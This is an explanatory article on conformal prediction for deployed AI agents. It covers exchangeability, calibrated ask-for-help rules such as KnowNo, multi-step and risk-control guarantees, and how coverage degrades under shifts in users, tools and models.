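# Exchangeability and conformal prediction for deployed AI agents

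## What does conformal prediction promise about an AI agent, and on what condition?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for attaching an error rate to a predictive model's output. It gives a set of answers instead of a single one, and makes the set large enough to contain the correct answer with a probability the user chose beforehand, such as 90 percent. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed it from the late 1990s on. The method assumes nothing about the model, which may be an opaque neural network, but it does assume that the data are exchangeable. This means, roughly, that the new case was equally likely to appear at any position in the sequence of cases.

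An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions through tools over several steps to complete a task. Conformal prediction is attractive for agents because an agent must constantly either go ahead on its own or stop and ask a person, and its owner could use a guaranteed error rate to decide when it should ask. But an agent meets new users, tools and environments, and its own actions change what it meets next, so there is reason to doubt the exchangeability assumption.

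Language models do not decide well by themselves when to act and when to escalate to a human. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models from four families on yes-or-no decisions taken from records of human choices (hotel cancellations, loan applications, toxic comments, film preferences). After each prediction, the model had to implement it or escalate. If escalating costs $c_\ell$ in human labour, a wrong action costs $c_w$, and the model's estimate of its own accuracy is right, then the policy with the lowest expected cost is to escalate whenever that estimate falls below $1 - c_\ell/c_w$. If a wrong action costs four times as much as escalating, this threshold is 75 percent. But the models' estimates, inferred from how often each model escalated, were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. The accuracy at which a model went from mostly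 escalating to mostly acting ranged from about 54 percent for some models to above 91 percent for others, and neither size nor family predicted it.

A rule that takes a model's confidence at face value inherits any errors in that confidence. Conformal prediction treats the confidence as a score of unknown meaning and uses past cases to determine how far to rely on it.

### From a score to a rule for asking

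The commonly used version is split conformal prediction, which uses separate data to train the model and to set the cut-off. Suppose a company runs an office agent that handles requests such as "move my Thursday call with the auditors" or "send Maria the contract". For each request, the agent's language model lists a few candidate actions and gives each one a probability. The company's calibration set is 99 past requests for which somebody recorded the correct action. The company will tolerate an error rate $\alpha$ of 10 percent. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives a four-step recipe, which for this agent runs as follows.

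1. Choose a nonconformity score $s(x,y)$, a number that says how badly action $y$ fits the model's prediction for request $x$. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the model gave to $y$.
2. Compute the score of the correct action on each of the $n = 99$ calibration tasks.
3. Sort the scores and take the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$ (the brackets mean rounding up). Here that is $\lceil 100 \times 0.9 \rceil$, the 90th smallest score.
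4. For a new request, keep every candidate action whose score is at most $\hat q$. The actions kept form the prediction set: $C(x) = \{y : s(x,y) \le \hat q\}$.

The ask-for-help rule uses the prediction set to decide when the agent should act alone. If the set holds exactly one action, the agent takes it, and otherwise it asks a person. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.83, so the agent keeps any action with a probability of at least 0.17. Given a request to move a call, the agent might assign 0.91 to one candidate and almost nothing to the rest, so it moves the call. Given "Send Maria the contract" in a firm with two Marias, it might assign 0.55 to one and 0.38 to the other. Both stay in the set, so the agent asks which Maria to send it to.

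The formula in step 3 also determines how much data a given error target requires. A 10 percent target requires at least nine tasks, and with exactly nine the threshold is the largest score. With only eight, the formula requires a ninth score, so the threshold becomes infinite, every candidate stays in the set, and the agent asks about every task that has more than one candidate. A 1 percent target requires at least 99 tasks. A company that wants at most one error in a thousand has to record the correct action for at least 999 past requests before the method can rule out any candidates.

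### The rank argument

Conformal prediction guarantees that the prediction set contains the correct action with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This probability is called coverage, and the probability that the set omits the correct action is called miscoverage.

Let $S_1, \dots, S_{99}$ be the calibration scores and $S_{100}$ the score of the correct action on the new request. $S_{100}$ has a definite value, but nobody can compute it until the correct action is known. Because of how the agent builds its set, the set contains the correct action exactly when $S_{100} \le \hat q$.

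We assume for now that no two of the 100 scores are equal. The new score is at or below the 90th smallest of the other 99 exactly when at most 89 of them lie below it, which means it is among the 90 smallest of all 100. This is true of any 100 different numbers, whatever their source.

Then comes the one step that uses the assumption. If the 100 scores are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to stand in any of the 100 places. Hence

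$$P\big(Y_{100} \in C(X_{100})\big) = P(\text{rank of } S_{100} \le 90) = \frac{90}{100},$$

where $X_{100}$ is the new request and $Y_{100}$ its correct action. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove the general form: without ties, coverage is exactly $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil/(n+1)$, which is never below $1-\alpha$ and never more than $1/(n+1)$ above it. Tied scores can push coverage higher but not below the target.

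This argument does not depend on the quality of the model. If the model's probabilities were replaced with random noise, coverage would still be 90 percent, because the threshold would be set to let 90 percent of the correct actions through. The sets would be large and useless, and the agent would ask nearly all the time. That would be inconvenient for the company, but the guarantee would still hold. If exchangeability fails, the company loses the guarantee, because the argument cannot produce a probability without the equal chances.

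The scoring rule must also be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration answers, a smaller condition that is easy to break in practice. Angelopoulos and colleagues include an exercise in which the user has two trained models, runs both on the calibration set and keeps the one with the smaller error. The guarantee then no longer holds, even though the data are exchangeable, because the model was chosen for how well it did on the calibration cases and not on the new one. A developer who tunes an agent's prompt on the same 99 requests that later set its threshold breaks the condition in much the same way.

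### What exchangeability means

A list of random observations $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ is exchangeable if reordering it leaves its joint probability distribution unchanged:

$$(Z_1, \dots, Z_n) \overset{d}{=} (Z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, Z_{\sigma(n)}) \quad \text{for every permutation } \sigma,$$

where the sign in the middle means "has the same distribution as".

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and textbook statements of the conformal guarantee often assume such draws, but exchangeability is a weaker condition. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example with two items, each 0 or 1. The pairs (0,1) and (1,0) have probability 3/8 each, and the pairs (0,0) and (1,1) have probability 1/8 each. If 1 stands for a request that the agent finds hard, each request is hard half the time, but after a hard first request the second is hard only a quarter of the time, so the two are not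 independent. They are still exchangeable, because swapping them leaves the probability of every pair unchanged.

In a more practical case, suppose the company pulls 100 old requests from its archive, shuffles them, labels 99 and runs the office agent on the one left over. The shuffle makes every order equally likely, so the requests are exchangeable and the 90 percent guarantee holds, even though the requests are far from independent. Anyone who knows the batch and has seen 99 of its requests can name the last.

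A list of 99 requests from the finance department followed by the first request from the legal department is not exchangeable, even if all the requests are independent, because the legal request always comes last. If legal requests are harder for the model, the new score will tend to rank near the top of the 100 scores. Suppose the finance scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the legal scores evenly between 0 and 1.2. The threshold will then average 0.90, and the correct legal action will fall under it with probability 0.90/1.2, or 75 percent, while the company's dashboard still shows 90 percent.

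Strictly, the proof requires only that the scores be exchangeable. People usually justify this assumption by arguing that the tasks are exchangeable and the scoring rule does not change, which together are sufficient. For a deployed agent, the assumption can therefore fail if the tasks that arrive change, or if the score that the same task would receive changes.

### One calibration set or many

The 90 percent is an average over both the random draw of the new task and the random draw of the 99 calibration tasks. The second draw is easy to forget because a company normally has a single calibration set and keeps using it.

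A calibration set that happens to contain too many easy requests gives a threshold that is too low, which reduces coverage on all later tasks. If the tasks are independent draws from one distribution and the scores have no ties, the long-run coverage from a fixed set of 99 varies from set to set according to a Beta(90, 10) distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. Only the ranks of the scores matter, so we can treat the scores as uniform random draws between 0 and 1. The coverage is then the 90th smallest of the 99 draws, which has this Beta distribution.

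About 46 percent of calibration sets of 99 tasks leave the company with a true coverage below 90 percent, and about 6 percent leave it below 85. A larger set narrows this spread, but halving the spread takes about four times as many tasks. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration points as a rough guide, which at this target typically puts coverage between 88 and 92 percent. The company could instead keep its 99 tasks and raise the threshold. To be 99 percent sure of covering at least 90 percent of future tasks, it would have to use the 96th smallest score instead of the 90th, and the agent would ask more questions.

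The Beta result needs more than the exchangeability of 100 tasks. Once 99 requests in the shuffled archive have been labelled, only one is left. Its action is either in the set or not, so coverage given the calibration set is 1 or 0, although the average over shuffles is still 90 percent.

An operator sees coverage over a limited number of tasks, such as the next hundred requests, rather than an average over imaginary calibration sets or an endless run of tasks. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) derives what to expect in that case. If past and future tasks together are exchangeable, any two patterns of hits and misses with the same number of hits are equally likely, which determines the distribution of the number of hits. For the office agent, the share of the next 100 requests covered has a standard deviation of a little over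 4 points, so a month at 86 percent is no evidence that anything has gone wrong. Misses also cluster slightly even when the assumption holds. A miss is weak evidence that the threshold came out low, so after one miss the chance of missing the next task rises from 10 in 100 to 11 in 101.

The guarantee also averages over kinds of task. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine two groups of people, with coverage of 100 percent in the group that makes up 90 percent of cases and zero in the other. Overall coverage is then 90 percent, as promised. For the office agent, the smaller group could be payments. The company can calibrate separately for groups it has named in advance and has enough data on, but this approach has hard limits.

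### Coverage, success and the rate of asking

A company that deploys an agent cares about whether the agent completes tasks correctly and how often a person has to intervene. Coverage measures neither, and inferring either from it requires further assumptions.

The argument from coverage to success assumes that a person answers correctly when the agent asks for help. If the prediction set contains only the right action, the agent takes it. If the set contains the right action among several, the person picks it. So if the helper is always correct and the right action works when the agent takes it, the agent succeeds at least as often as the set contains the right action. If the helper clicks on the top option without reading, the argument no longer holds, and more calibration data can't fix that.

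The error rate among the tasks the agent does alone is a separate quantity, and I think most people have it in mind when they hear "90 percent".

The coverage guarantee does not bound the error rate among actions the agent takes without asking. Suppose the agent acts alone when its prediction set contains only one action, and asks for help otherwise. Of 1,000 requests, it handles 400 alone and asks about 600, and the prediction set misses the correct action on 100. Coverage is 90 percent, but all 100 misses could fall among the 400, making a quarter of the agent's unsupervised actions wrong. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend checking coverage separately by set size, and for this agent the sets to check are those with one action.

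The guarantee also does not limit how often the agent asks for help. That frequency depends on how well the scores separate right actions from wrong ones, and an agent with poor scores can meet any coverage target by asking about nearly everything.

Miscoverage also treats every miss alike, although some errors are worse than others. An agent that has to attach the relevant files, for example, may leave out one of ten or all ten. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to bound the expected value of a chosen loss, such as the share of relevant files left out. Let $\lambda$ be a setting that makes the output more cautious as it rises (here, more files attached), let $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ be the average loss on the $n$ calibration tasks at that setting, and let $B$ be the largest possible loss. The procedure picks $$\hat\lambda = \inf\left\{\lambda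 : \frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\},$$ the least cautious setting that satisfies the inequality. If the tasks are exchangeable, the expected loss on the next task is then at most $\alpha$. With 99 tasks, losses between 0 and 1 and a 10 percent target, the inequality allows a total calibration loss of 9. If every loss is all or nothing, nine tasks may score above the threshold, so the threshold is again the 90th smallest score. The guarantee also requires that the loss never rise as $\lambda$ rises. A loss that counts both a person's time and the agent's mistakes can break this condition, and without it the expected loss may come arbitrarily close to $B$. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the proof into two steps, showing first that a loss that never rises makes the chosen setting stable, meaning that it hardly depends on any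 single data point, and then that stability gives the bound. The bound may therefore hold for other losses if someone can prove stability for them in another way.

### KnowNo, where the ask-for-help rule began

The rule of acting only when the prediction set contains a single option goes back to KnowNo, a robotics system that Ren, Dixit and colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind presented in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). They built it for robots that take instructions in ordinary language and use a language model to plan. In their running example, a robot is told to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal.

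A language model can phrase the same plan in many ways, and a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length, so raw sentence probabilities make poor scores. KnowNo avoids this problem by turning planning into a multiple-choice question. The model writes four candidate plans, labelled A to D, the system adds option E for "an option not listed here", and the model then chooses a letter. The probability of each letter is the model's confidence in that option, and the score is one minus that probability, as in the office example. If the prediction set contains more than one letter, the robot shows the options to a person, who picks the right one or halts the robot if it is missing.

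The group used 400 calibration scenarios, which took about an hour and a half to label in the single-step setting. To get a guarantee for that particular set, they used the Beta distribution to choose an error level strict enough that they could be 99 percent sure of reaching the target coverage. For a target error of 15 percent, that level is about 11 percent. Their Proposition 1 states that, with this confidence, the robot completes at least the target share of new single-step tasks, provided that the helper is accurate and the new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios.

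In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls around a table under deliberately ambiguous instructions, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, "a few blocks", or "next to" when the person meant a particular side. With a target of 85 percent success and 200 trials per method in each setting, KnowNo stayed closest to the target overall. The fairest comparison is with Simple Set, which treats the model's probabilities as accurate and adds options until their probabilities sum to the desired level. In the more ambiguous settings, KnowNo needed up to 24 percent less human help than Simple Set at some success levels.

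The group then took the system to a real robot in an office kitchen, again with single-step tasks and a target of 85 percent.

| Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Simple Set, tuned to the same planning success | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| No help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The theorem applies to the correct-plan column, where KnowNo met its target. The robot's task completion rate was 11 percentage points lower because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan, and the guarantee assumes that it can execute any plan it chooses. Help raised planning success by 25 percentage points, and the robot asked for it on two thirds of the tasks (last column).

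The choice of language model changed how often the system asked for help but had little effect on planning success. The group tested GPT-3.5 without running the physical robot and found that it favoured options D and E regardless of their content. It still reached 87 percent correct plans, but only by asking for help on 86 percent of tasks, compared with 67 percent for a version of Google's PaLM 2 tuned to follow instructions. This is a milder case of the noise argument from the proof.

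These models are long out of date, and KnowNo matters now because the rule took shape there. The rule isn't specific to robot arms. A software agent can list candidate tool calls, include a "none of these" option and calibrate the scores in the same way, as the office agent does. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju instead derive their threshold from costs, and get their best results by training a model to work through the expected cost before it decides.

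The KnowNo experiments could not test the exchangeability assumption, because the researchers defined a distribution of scenarios for each experiment and drew the calibration scenarios at random from it. This made the calibration and test scenarios exchangeable by design. The results confirm that the method works for a single choice when exchangeability holds. A run of many steps needs a further argument, because each action changes what the agent sees next. The owner of an office agent has no such distribution to draw from, only the requests that happened to come in before the threshold was set.

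## What must be exchangeable: a single step, a task or a whole run?

So far the office agent has made one decision per request. Suppose it now receives "Set up a call with the auditors and send them the contract beforehand". It searches the contacts, reads two calendars, books a slot, looks for the contract, and writes and sends an email. If it picks the wrong firm of auditors at the start, it will read the wrong calendar and email the contract to the wrong people, and each later step may look sensible given the one before.

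The steps of such a run are not exchangeable. The first step always starts from the request alone and the fifth always follows four tool results, so swapping them changes the joint distribution. If a company pooled the steps of 99 runs, it would have several hundred scores, but it could not claim that the next step's score is equally likely to take any rank among them.

### Ten steps at 90 percent

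Suppose the company gets around this by calibrating each position separately, all the first steps together, then all the second steps, and so on. Every step now has a valid guarantee. Let $E_k$ be the event that the prediction set at step $k$ omits the correct action. For a run of $K$ steps, the union bound gives

$$P(E_1 \cup \dots \cup E_K) \le \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(E_k) \le K\alpha.$$

With ten steps at 10 percent miscoverage, the right-hand side is 100 percent, so the bound rules nothing out. If the misses were independent, all ten sets would contain the correct action in $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 percent, of runs. Without independence, the guarantees are compatible with any figure from 0 percent (every run contains exactly one miss) to 90 percent (all the misses fall in the same tenth of the runs).

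The company can recover a guarantee for the run by dividing the allowed error rate among the steps, which statisticians call the Bonferroni correction. If each of ten steps has an error rate of at most 1 percent, the rate for the run is at most 10 percent, regardless of how the errors depend on each other. But a 1 percent target requires at least 99 calibration examples of each step, and a run of fifty steps, at 0.2 percent each, requires at least 499 of each. The stricter thresholds also add more actions to each set, so the agent asks more often.

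Confidence scores have the same problem even without conformal prediction. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in which an agent's confidence is accurate at every step but misleading about the run. In their experiments with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, errors at different steps of the same run were correlated, so multiplying the step probabilities would not have given the right probability of success for the run. Pooling early and late steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the late steps.

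### Scoring a run by its worst step

The standard approach is to calibrate on whole runs. This lets the steps within a run depend on each other in any way, as long as the 99 past runs and the next one are exchangeable as complete objects. Numbers computed from each run by the same formula are then exchangeable too, so the rank argument works with runs in place of tasks.

For the multi-step version of KnowNo, Ren and colleagues chose the score of the worst step:

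$$S = \max_{t}\, s(x^t, y^t),$$

where $x^t$ is the situation at step $t$ and $y^t$ the correct action there. If the model gave the correct actions in a three-step run probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.88, the step scores are 0.05, 0.40 and 0.12, and the run's score is 0.40. The threshold $\hat q$ is again the 90th smallest of the 99 run scores.

The robot must build a prediction set at each step, before the run is over. It can do this because the run's score is its largest step score, which is at most $\hat q$ exactly when every step score is. The robot therefore applies the same threshold at each step, and its sets contain the entire correct sequence exactly when the run's score is at most $\hat q$.

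This needs far less data than the Bonferroni correction. Nine runs of any length are enough for a finite threshold at a 10 percent target. If the scores of ten steps were independent, the threshold would be near each step's 99th percentile ($0.9^{1/10} \approx 0.99$), about where the Bonferroni correction would put it. It is lower when the difficult steps are concentrated in a few runs, so the robot asks less often.

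The calibration runs record what happens when every action is correct, whereas the deployed robot may make a mistake and reach situations that none of them contain. The guarantee still holds because a person helps when the robot is unsure. A hypothetical version of the new run, in which every action is correct, is exchangeable with the calibration runs, so with 90 percent probability all its prediction sets contain the correct action. When they do, the real run matches the hypothetical one. At each step, either the set holds only the correct action and the robot takes it, or the set holds several and the person picks the correct one, so the next step starts from the same situation in both runs. If a set omits the correct action, the real run may diverge and the calibration data can't be used to predict what follows, but the guarantee already counts that run as a failure.

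The drawback is that someone must supply a correct run for every calibration task, with the right action at each step. Logs of the agent's own attempts won't work because they contain its mistakes. Ren and colleagues took about four hours to label 400 multi-step scenarios, even though their runs were short.

Many tasks also have several correct paths. The office agent could find the contract before or after it books the call. KnowNo defines a single correct path by taking, at each step, the acceptable action to which the model gives the highest probability. The person must therefore choose the highest-ranked acceptable action, or the run moves onto a branch that the calibration never covered. So KnowNo lists the options in order of the model's confidence, and the person is asked to pick the first acceptable one.

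The other conditions are the same as in the single-step case. The guarantee also assumes that the model's text input describes every relevant object around the robot.

In the hardware test, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's tastes, only some of which were given in the prompt. With a target of 75 percent, KnowNo planned correctly in 76 percent of 50 trials and completed the task in 74 percent, compared with 41 and 38 percent without help. With so few trials the standard error is about 6 points, so the close match to the target is partly luck. The robot asked for help at 58 percent of steps and at least once in 92 percent of trials, so a person would save little time by not watching every run.

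Later planners kept the whole mission as the unit and tried to reduce this drawback. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extends the approach to teams. A planner that treats five robots with 20 possible decisions each as one machine has to choose among 3.2 million joint actions at every step. In the paper's system, S-ATLAS, the robots decide one after another, taking earlier choices into account, and each has its own prediction set. The operator can then see which robot's decision is uncertain. When a set holds more than one action, the team may try a different order before asking a person for help. The guarantee still assumes that scenarios are drawn independently from one distribution and that robots execute their skills without error.

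In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) kept the worst-step score but fine-tuned the model, adding a penalty when the prediction set contains both the correct action and the wrong action the model rates most likely. They recomputed the threshold at intervals during training. They report smaller sets and fewer requests for help than with ordinary fine-tuning. The final threshold needs calibration missions not used in the fine-tuning, just as a developer must not tune a prompt on the calibration requests.

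### Runs with no single correct route

Writing down the correct action at every step is feasible for sorting toy food, but an agent that searches documents and calls tools may have hundreds of reasonable routes. In *ToolChain-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) instead calibrate on the agent's own runs, as they happened, and decide only whether to accept the result or intervene.

While the agent works, each step $j$ receives a risk score $S_j$ between 0 and 1, for instance one minus the retriever's confidence in the passage it found. The run's score is

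$$S = 1 - \prod_{j}(1 - S_j),$$

which is high if any single step looks risky or if many look slightly risky. After the fact, an audit marks whether any step really failed; call this $Y$, equal to 1 for a failed run. The system accepts a run when $S \le \lambda$, and its loss is 1 if it accepts a failed run and 0 otherwise. Conformal risk control then sets $\lambda$ as high as the target allows. With 99 calibration runs and a target of 8 percent, the rule may accept no more than seven failed runs among the 99.

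Their theorem states that if complete runs are exchangeable, the expected loss on the next run is at most the target plus a small error from searching a finite grid of thresholds. Each action may depend on everything that happened earlier in the run. The proof is short because the loss is a function of the complete run, and the ordinary argument for risk control needs no assumptions about the steps within a run.

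Opoku and Banahene count an intervention as zero loss. That is reasonable if the intervention hands the case to a competent person, but an intervention can also let the agent retrieve again or call a safer tool, and the theorem doesn't cover the answer the agent then gives.

They also show what a check on the final answer alone can miss. Let $A$ be 1 if the system accepts the run, $V$ be 1 if the final answer is visibly wrong, and $U$ be 1 if something failed earlier, such as a retrieval that found the wrong document. Then

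$$E[A \cdot Y] = E[A V] + E[A(1-V)U].$$

A rule calibrated on final answers controls only the first term. Suppose that in 1,000 runs the office agent returns 40 wrong answers and 60 answers that look correct but are based on the wrong contract. Checking only the final answers gives a risk of 4 percent, but the risk for the whole run is 10 percent.

This follows directly from counting upstream failures as failures. Someone who wants only a correct answer may not care that the agent used the wrong document to reach it. The second term matters more for agents that take actions along the way, because an accurate final summary doesn't undo an email sent to the wrong auditors.

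The largest test used SQuAD, a public set of questions with passages that answer them. For each task the agent chose a route, retrieved a passage, sometimes called a counting tool, checked whether the passage supported the answer, and then answered or intervened. Halfway through, the tasks became harder, with more distracting passages and more tool use. The target risk was 8 percent, and these are the results on the harder half:

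| Rule | Accepted although the run had failed |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 35.5% |
| Prompt and retrieval only | 14.5% |
| Whole run, fixed threshold | 22.9% |
| Full ToolChain-CRC | 5.5% |

The third row fits the paper's thesis poorly. The fixed whole-run rule had stayed under the target in all the simulated and scripted tests, but here it reached nearly three times the target and did worse than a rule that ignored the final answer. The harder tasks were no longer exchangeable with the calibration runs, so the theorem did not apply. The full method adds weights that favour calibration runs similar to the current ones. It met the target by intervening on 86.4 percent of tasks, compared with 56.4 percent for the final-answer rule.

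Those interventions were mostly justified. Out of 1,000 tasks, the final-answer rule accepted 436 runs, of which 355 were failures, and the full method accepted 136, of which 55 were failures. Both accepted 81 successful runs, but the full method accepted 300 fewer failures. Even so, 40 percent of the runs it accepted were failures. As with coverage, the guarantee limits failures as a share of all tasks, not of the tasks that the agent completes alone.

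Opoku and Banahene's benchmark used deterministic tools and made no calls to a commercial language model, so that others could reproduce it. They acknowledge that it is not the same as a deployed agent. The benchmark tests the method's statistics, but it provides little evidence about how well anyone could score a real agent's steps.

### Stages that someone else calibrated

Calibrating on whole runs requires scores for every step on the same tasks. A company that buys its components from different vendors may have only a separate certificate for each one. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, August 2026) examines what such a company can still claim. The example is an agent that classifies network traffic and then identifies the variant of any attack it finds. Li tested six open models on two datasets, with a target of 90 percent coverage for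 both stages together, and used a Bonferroni split to allow each stage 5 percent miscoverage.

Average coverage was 92.7 percent across the twelve combinations of model and dataset, and the lowest was 89.4 percent, which is within ordinary sampling error. For two stages, the exact risk that at least one misses is $p_1 + p_2 - q$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the stages' miscoverage rates and $q$ is the probability that both miss. The Bonferroni bound, $p_1 + p_2$, therefore overstates the risk by $q$. The correlation between the two stages' misses averaged 0.30, but it was 0.01 on one dataset and 0.58 on the other. If both stages have a miscoverage rate of 5 percent, a correlation of 0.30 gives a joint risk of about 8.3 percent, compared with the Bonferroni bound of 10 percent. The difference is modest, so the bound is good enough for a short pipeline.

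Li first measured this correlation at 0.78, but in that version the second stage's label was a fixed renaming of the first's, so the two stages were bound to fail together. Replacing the second task with a real one removed most of the effect. Li then paired the first stage of one model with the second stage of another, and the correlation stayed at 0.51 on the dataset with correlated misses. Some traffic was hard for every model, so a company cannot make its stages fail independently by buying them from different suppliers.

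Longer pipelines are harder to audit. Li constructs two three-stage cases in which each stage fails half the time and each pair of stages fails together 27 percent of the time. In one case 73 percent of runs contain a failure, and in the other 96 percent do. An audit of single stages and pairs could not distinguish the two cases, so auditors have to examine complete runs. When all the scores are available on common calibration data, Li recommends calibrating on the worst stage's score, which is the score KnowNo uses.

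The security agent is also an easy test, because both stages read the same traffic record and the first stage doesn't change what the second one reads. The prediction sets almost always held one label or none, so nearly every miss was an empty set, which would have gone to a person under the ask-for-help rule. All these figures come from traffic that matched the calibration data, and the first stage's coverage fell sharply when Li applied that stage to the other dataset.

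### Runs that share a user, a memory or a repository

All of these methods assume that runs, instead of steps, are exchangeable, but that assumption can also fail. Suppose the company calibrates the office agent on 100 runs, 20 from each of five employees, and then gives the agent to a sixth. Two runs by the same employee are more alike than two runs by different employees, because people have their own habits of phrasing and kinds of work. Swapping a calibration run with the sixth employee's run would break up a group of 20 similar runs, so the 101 runs are not exchangeable.

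In the extreme case, all of an employee's runs share one score. The threshold is the 91st smallest of 100 scores, which belongs to the employee with the highest score. If the six employees are exchangeable, the sixth employee's score is at or below the highest of the other five with probability 5/6, so coverage for new employees is 83 percent. No threshold chosen from the observed scores can raise it, because the 100 runs contain only five distinct scores.

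Real users differ less sharply. Suppose the company has 1,000 runs, 50 from each of 20 users, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between two runs of the same user in whether their scores exceed the threshold. When we compute the variance of the share of runs above the threshold, each run contributes its own variance and a covariance with each of the $m - 1$ other runs by the same user. The variance is therefore $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what independent runs would give, and the effective sample size is

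$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With $m = 50$ and a correlation of only 0.1, the denominator is 5.9, so 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 170 independent ones. True coverage would then lie roughly between 85 and 95 percent, instead of between 88 and 92 if all the runs were independent. More runs from the same people hardly help, since the effective sample size can never exceed 20/0.1, or 200, even if each of the 20 users contributes a million runs.

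Repeated evaluation on one dataset can also make a sample look larger than it is. Li split a single pool of traffic at random five times, so the test sets overlapped. Pooling them would have counted thousands of repeated measurements as independent evidence. Li instead computed a bound for each split and combined the five bounds.

Whether clustering does any harm depends on whom the agent will serve. If every future run came from the same 20 users in the same proportions, the 1,000 runs would represent them well. For a new user who is exchangeable with those 20, the company can restore exchangeability by drawing one run at random from each of the 20, calibrating on those runs and discarding the other 980. The new user's next run will then score at or below the 19th smallest of the 20 calibration scores with probability at least 19/21, or about 90.5 percent.

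A shared memory creates a different kind of dependence, in which earlier runs affect later ones but not the reverse. If the office agent notes after one run that "the auditors" means a particular firm, every later run reads that note, and a wrong note can cause errors in all of them. The memory is empty at the first run and full by the five-hundredth, so the order of the runs matters. The same problem arises when a coding agent's runs share a repository. Each run starts from code that includes the changes accepted so far, and a bug that the agent has fixed will not come up as a task again.

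In testing, a developer can remove this dependence by starting every run from the same saved copy of the memory or the repository. The guarantee then covers only a deployed agent that also starts every run from that copy, but resetting the agent this way defeats the purpose of having a memory or committing code. The developer can instead move up one more level and treat the whole history as the unit, as the company did with users. But a developer usually has only one shared memory and one main repository, so the calibration set would contain one history, and a 10 percent target needs at least nine.

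## What happens to the guarantee when users, tools and environments are new?

Suppose the company sets its threshold in March, using 99 independent requests from the finance department, and leaves the agent running. In May the sales department starts using it. In July the vendor of the calendar tool changes the tool's interface. In September the provider replaces the language model with a newer version. By October the arriving requests are not exchangeable with the calibration set, for three separate reasons.

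### Tasks, correct actions and scores

Once the threshold $\hat q$ is fixed, coverage is

$$P(S \le \hat q) = \sum_x p(x) \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \mathbf{1}\{s(x,y) \le \hat q\},$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that request $x$ arrives, $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that $y$ is the correct action for it, and the last factor is 1 if the score of $y$ is low enough to enter the prediction set and 0 if not. Each of the year's events changes one of these factors.

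The sales department changes $p(x)$. A request such as "Send the customer our standard terms" has the same correct action whoever makes it, but such requests were rare in March. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The recorded actions and scores are still right and only the proportions of requests are wrong, so one can try to correct for the shift by weighting the calibration tasks by likelihood ratios.

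The revised calendar tool changes $p(y \mid x)$. In March, the correct way to move a call was to edit the event's time. Suppose that under the new interface an edit no longer notifies the guests, so the agent has to cancel the event and create another. The request is the same, but the recorded action is now wrong. Weights can't correct the recorded action, so someone has to label the old tasks again.

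The new model changes $s(x,y)$, which is a score shift. The request and its correct action are the same as in March, but the old model gave that action a probability of 0.60 and the new one may give it 0.95 or 0.10. If the company knows the model has changed, it can compute a new threshold without collecting new labels, by running the new model on the 99 old requests and reusing their known answers.

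In deployment, one change often leads to others. A revised tool usually comes with a new description in the agent's prompt, which also changes the scores. Users may ask for different things once they learn what the agent does well.

### Real customers and simulated ones

Few developers have a large set of labelled runs with real customers before launch, so many use a second language model to simulate the customer. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, the simulated customer is given a task, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent talks to it and changes records in a database, and a program compares the final database with the expected one. If a company took its calibration runs from such a simulator, its guarantee would hold for simulated customers, but not necessarily for real ones.

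*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulators in the role of user, with the same agent (GPT-5.2) and the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent succeeded on 63.6 percent of tasks with people and on up to 77.8 percent with simulators. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people.

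Differences in the conversations may explain this. Of the turns GPT-4o wrote as a customer, 1 percent were short, compared with 29 percent of people's turns, and 49 percent were polite, compared with 15 percent. Simulated customers also tended to give a full name, an email address and an order number all at once, where a person might give a first name and say they need help with a return. When Zhou and colleagues added these findings to one simulator's prompt and reran 50 tasks, some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its success rates moved further away.

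An agent's success rate is an uncertain guide to its coverage. Suppose simulated customers write such clear requests that the 90th smallest calibration score is 0.20, so the agent keeps only actions with a probability of at least 0.80. A real customer with two open orders then writes "cancel my order", and the model gives one order 0.55 and the other 0.38. Neither reaches 0.80, so the prediction set is empty. It misses the correct action, but the agent only has to ask the customer which order to cancel. If the model instead assumes that the customer means the latest order and gives it 0.90, the agent may cancel the wrong one.

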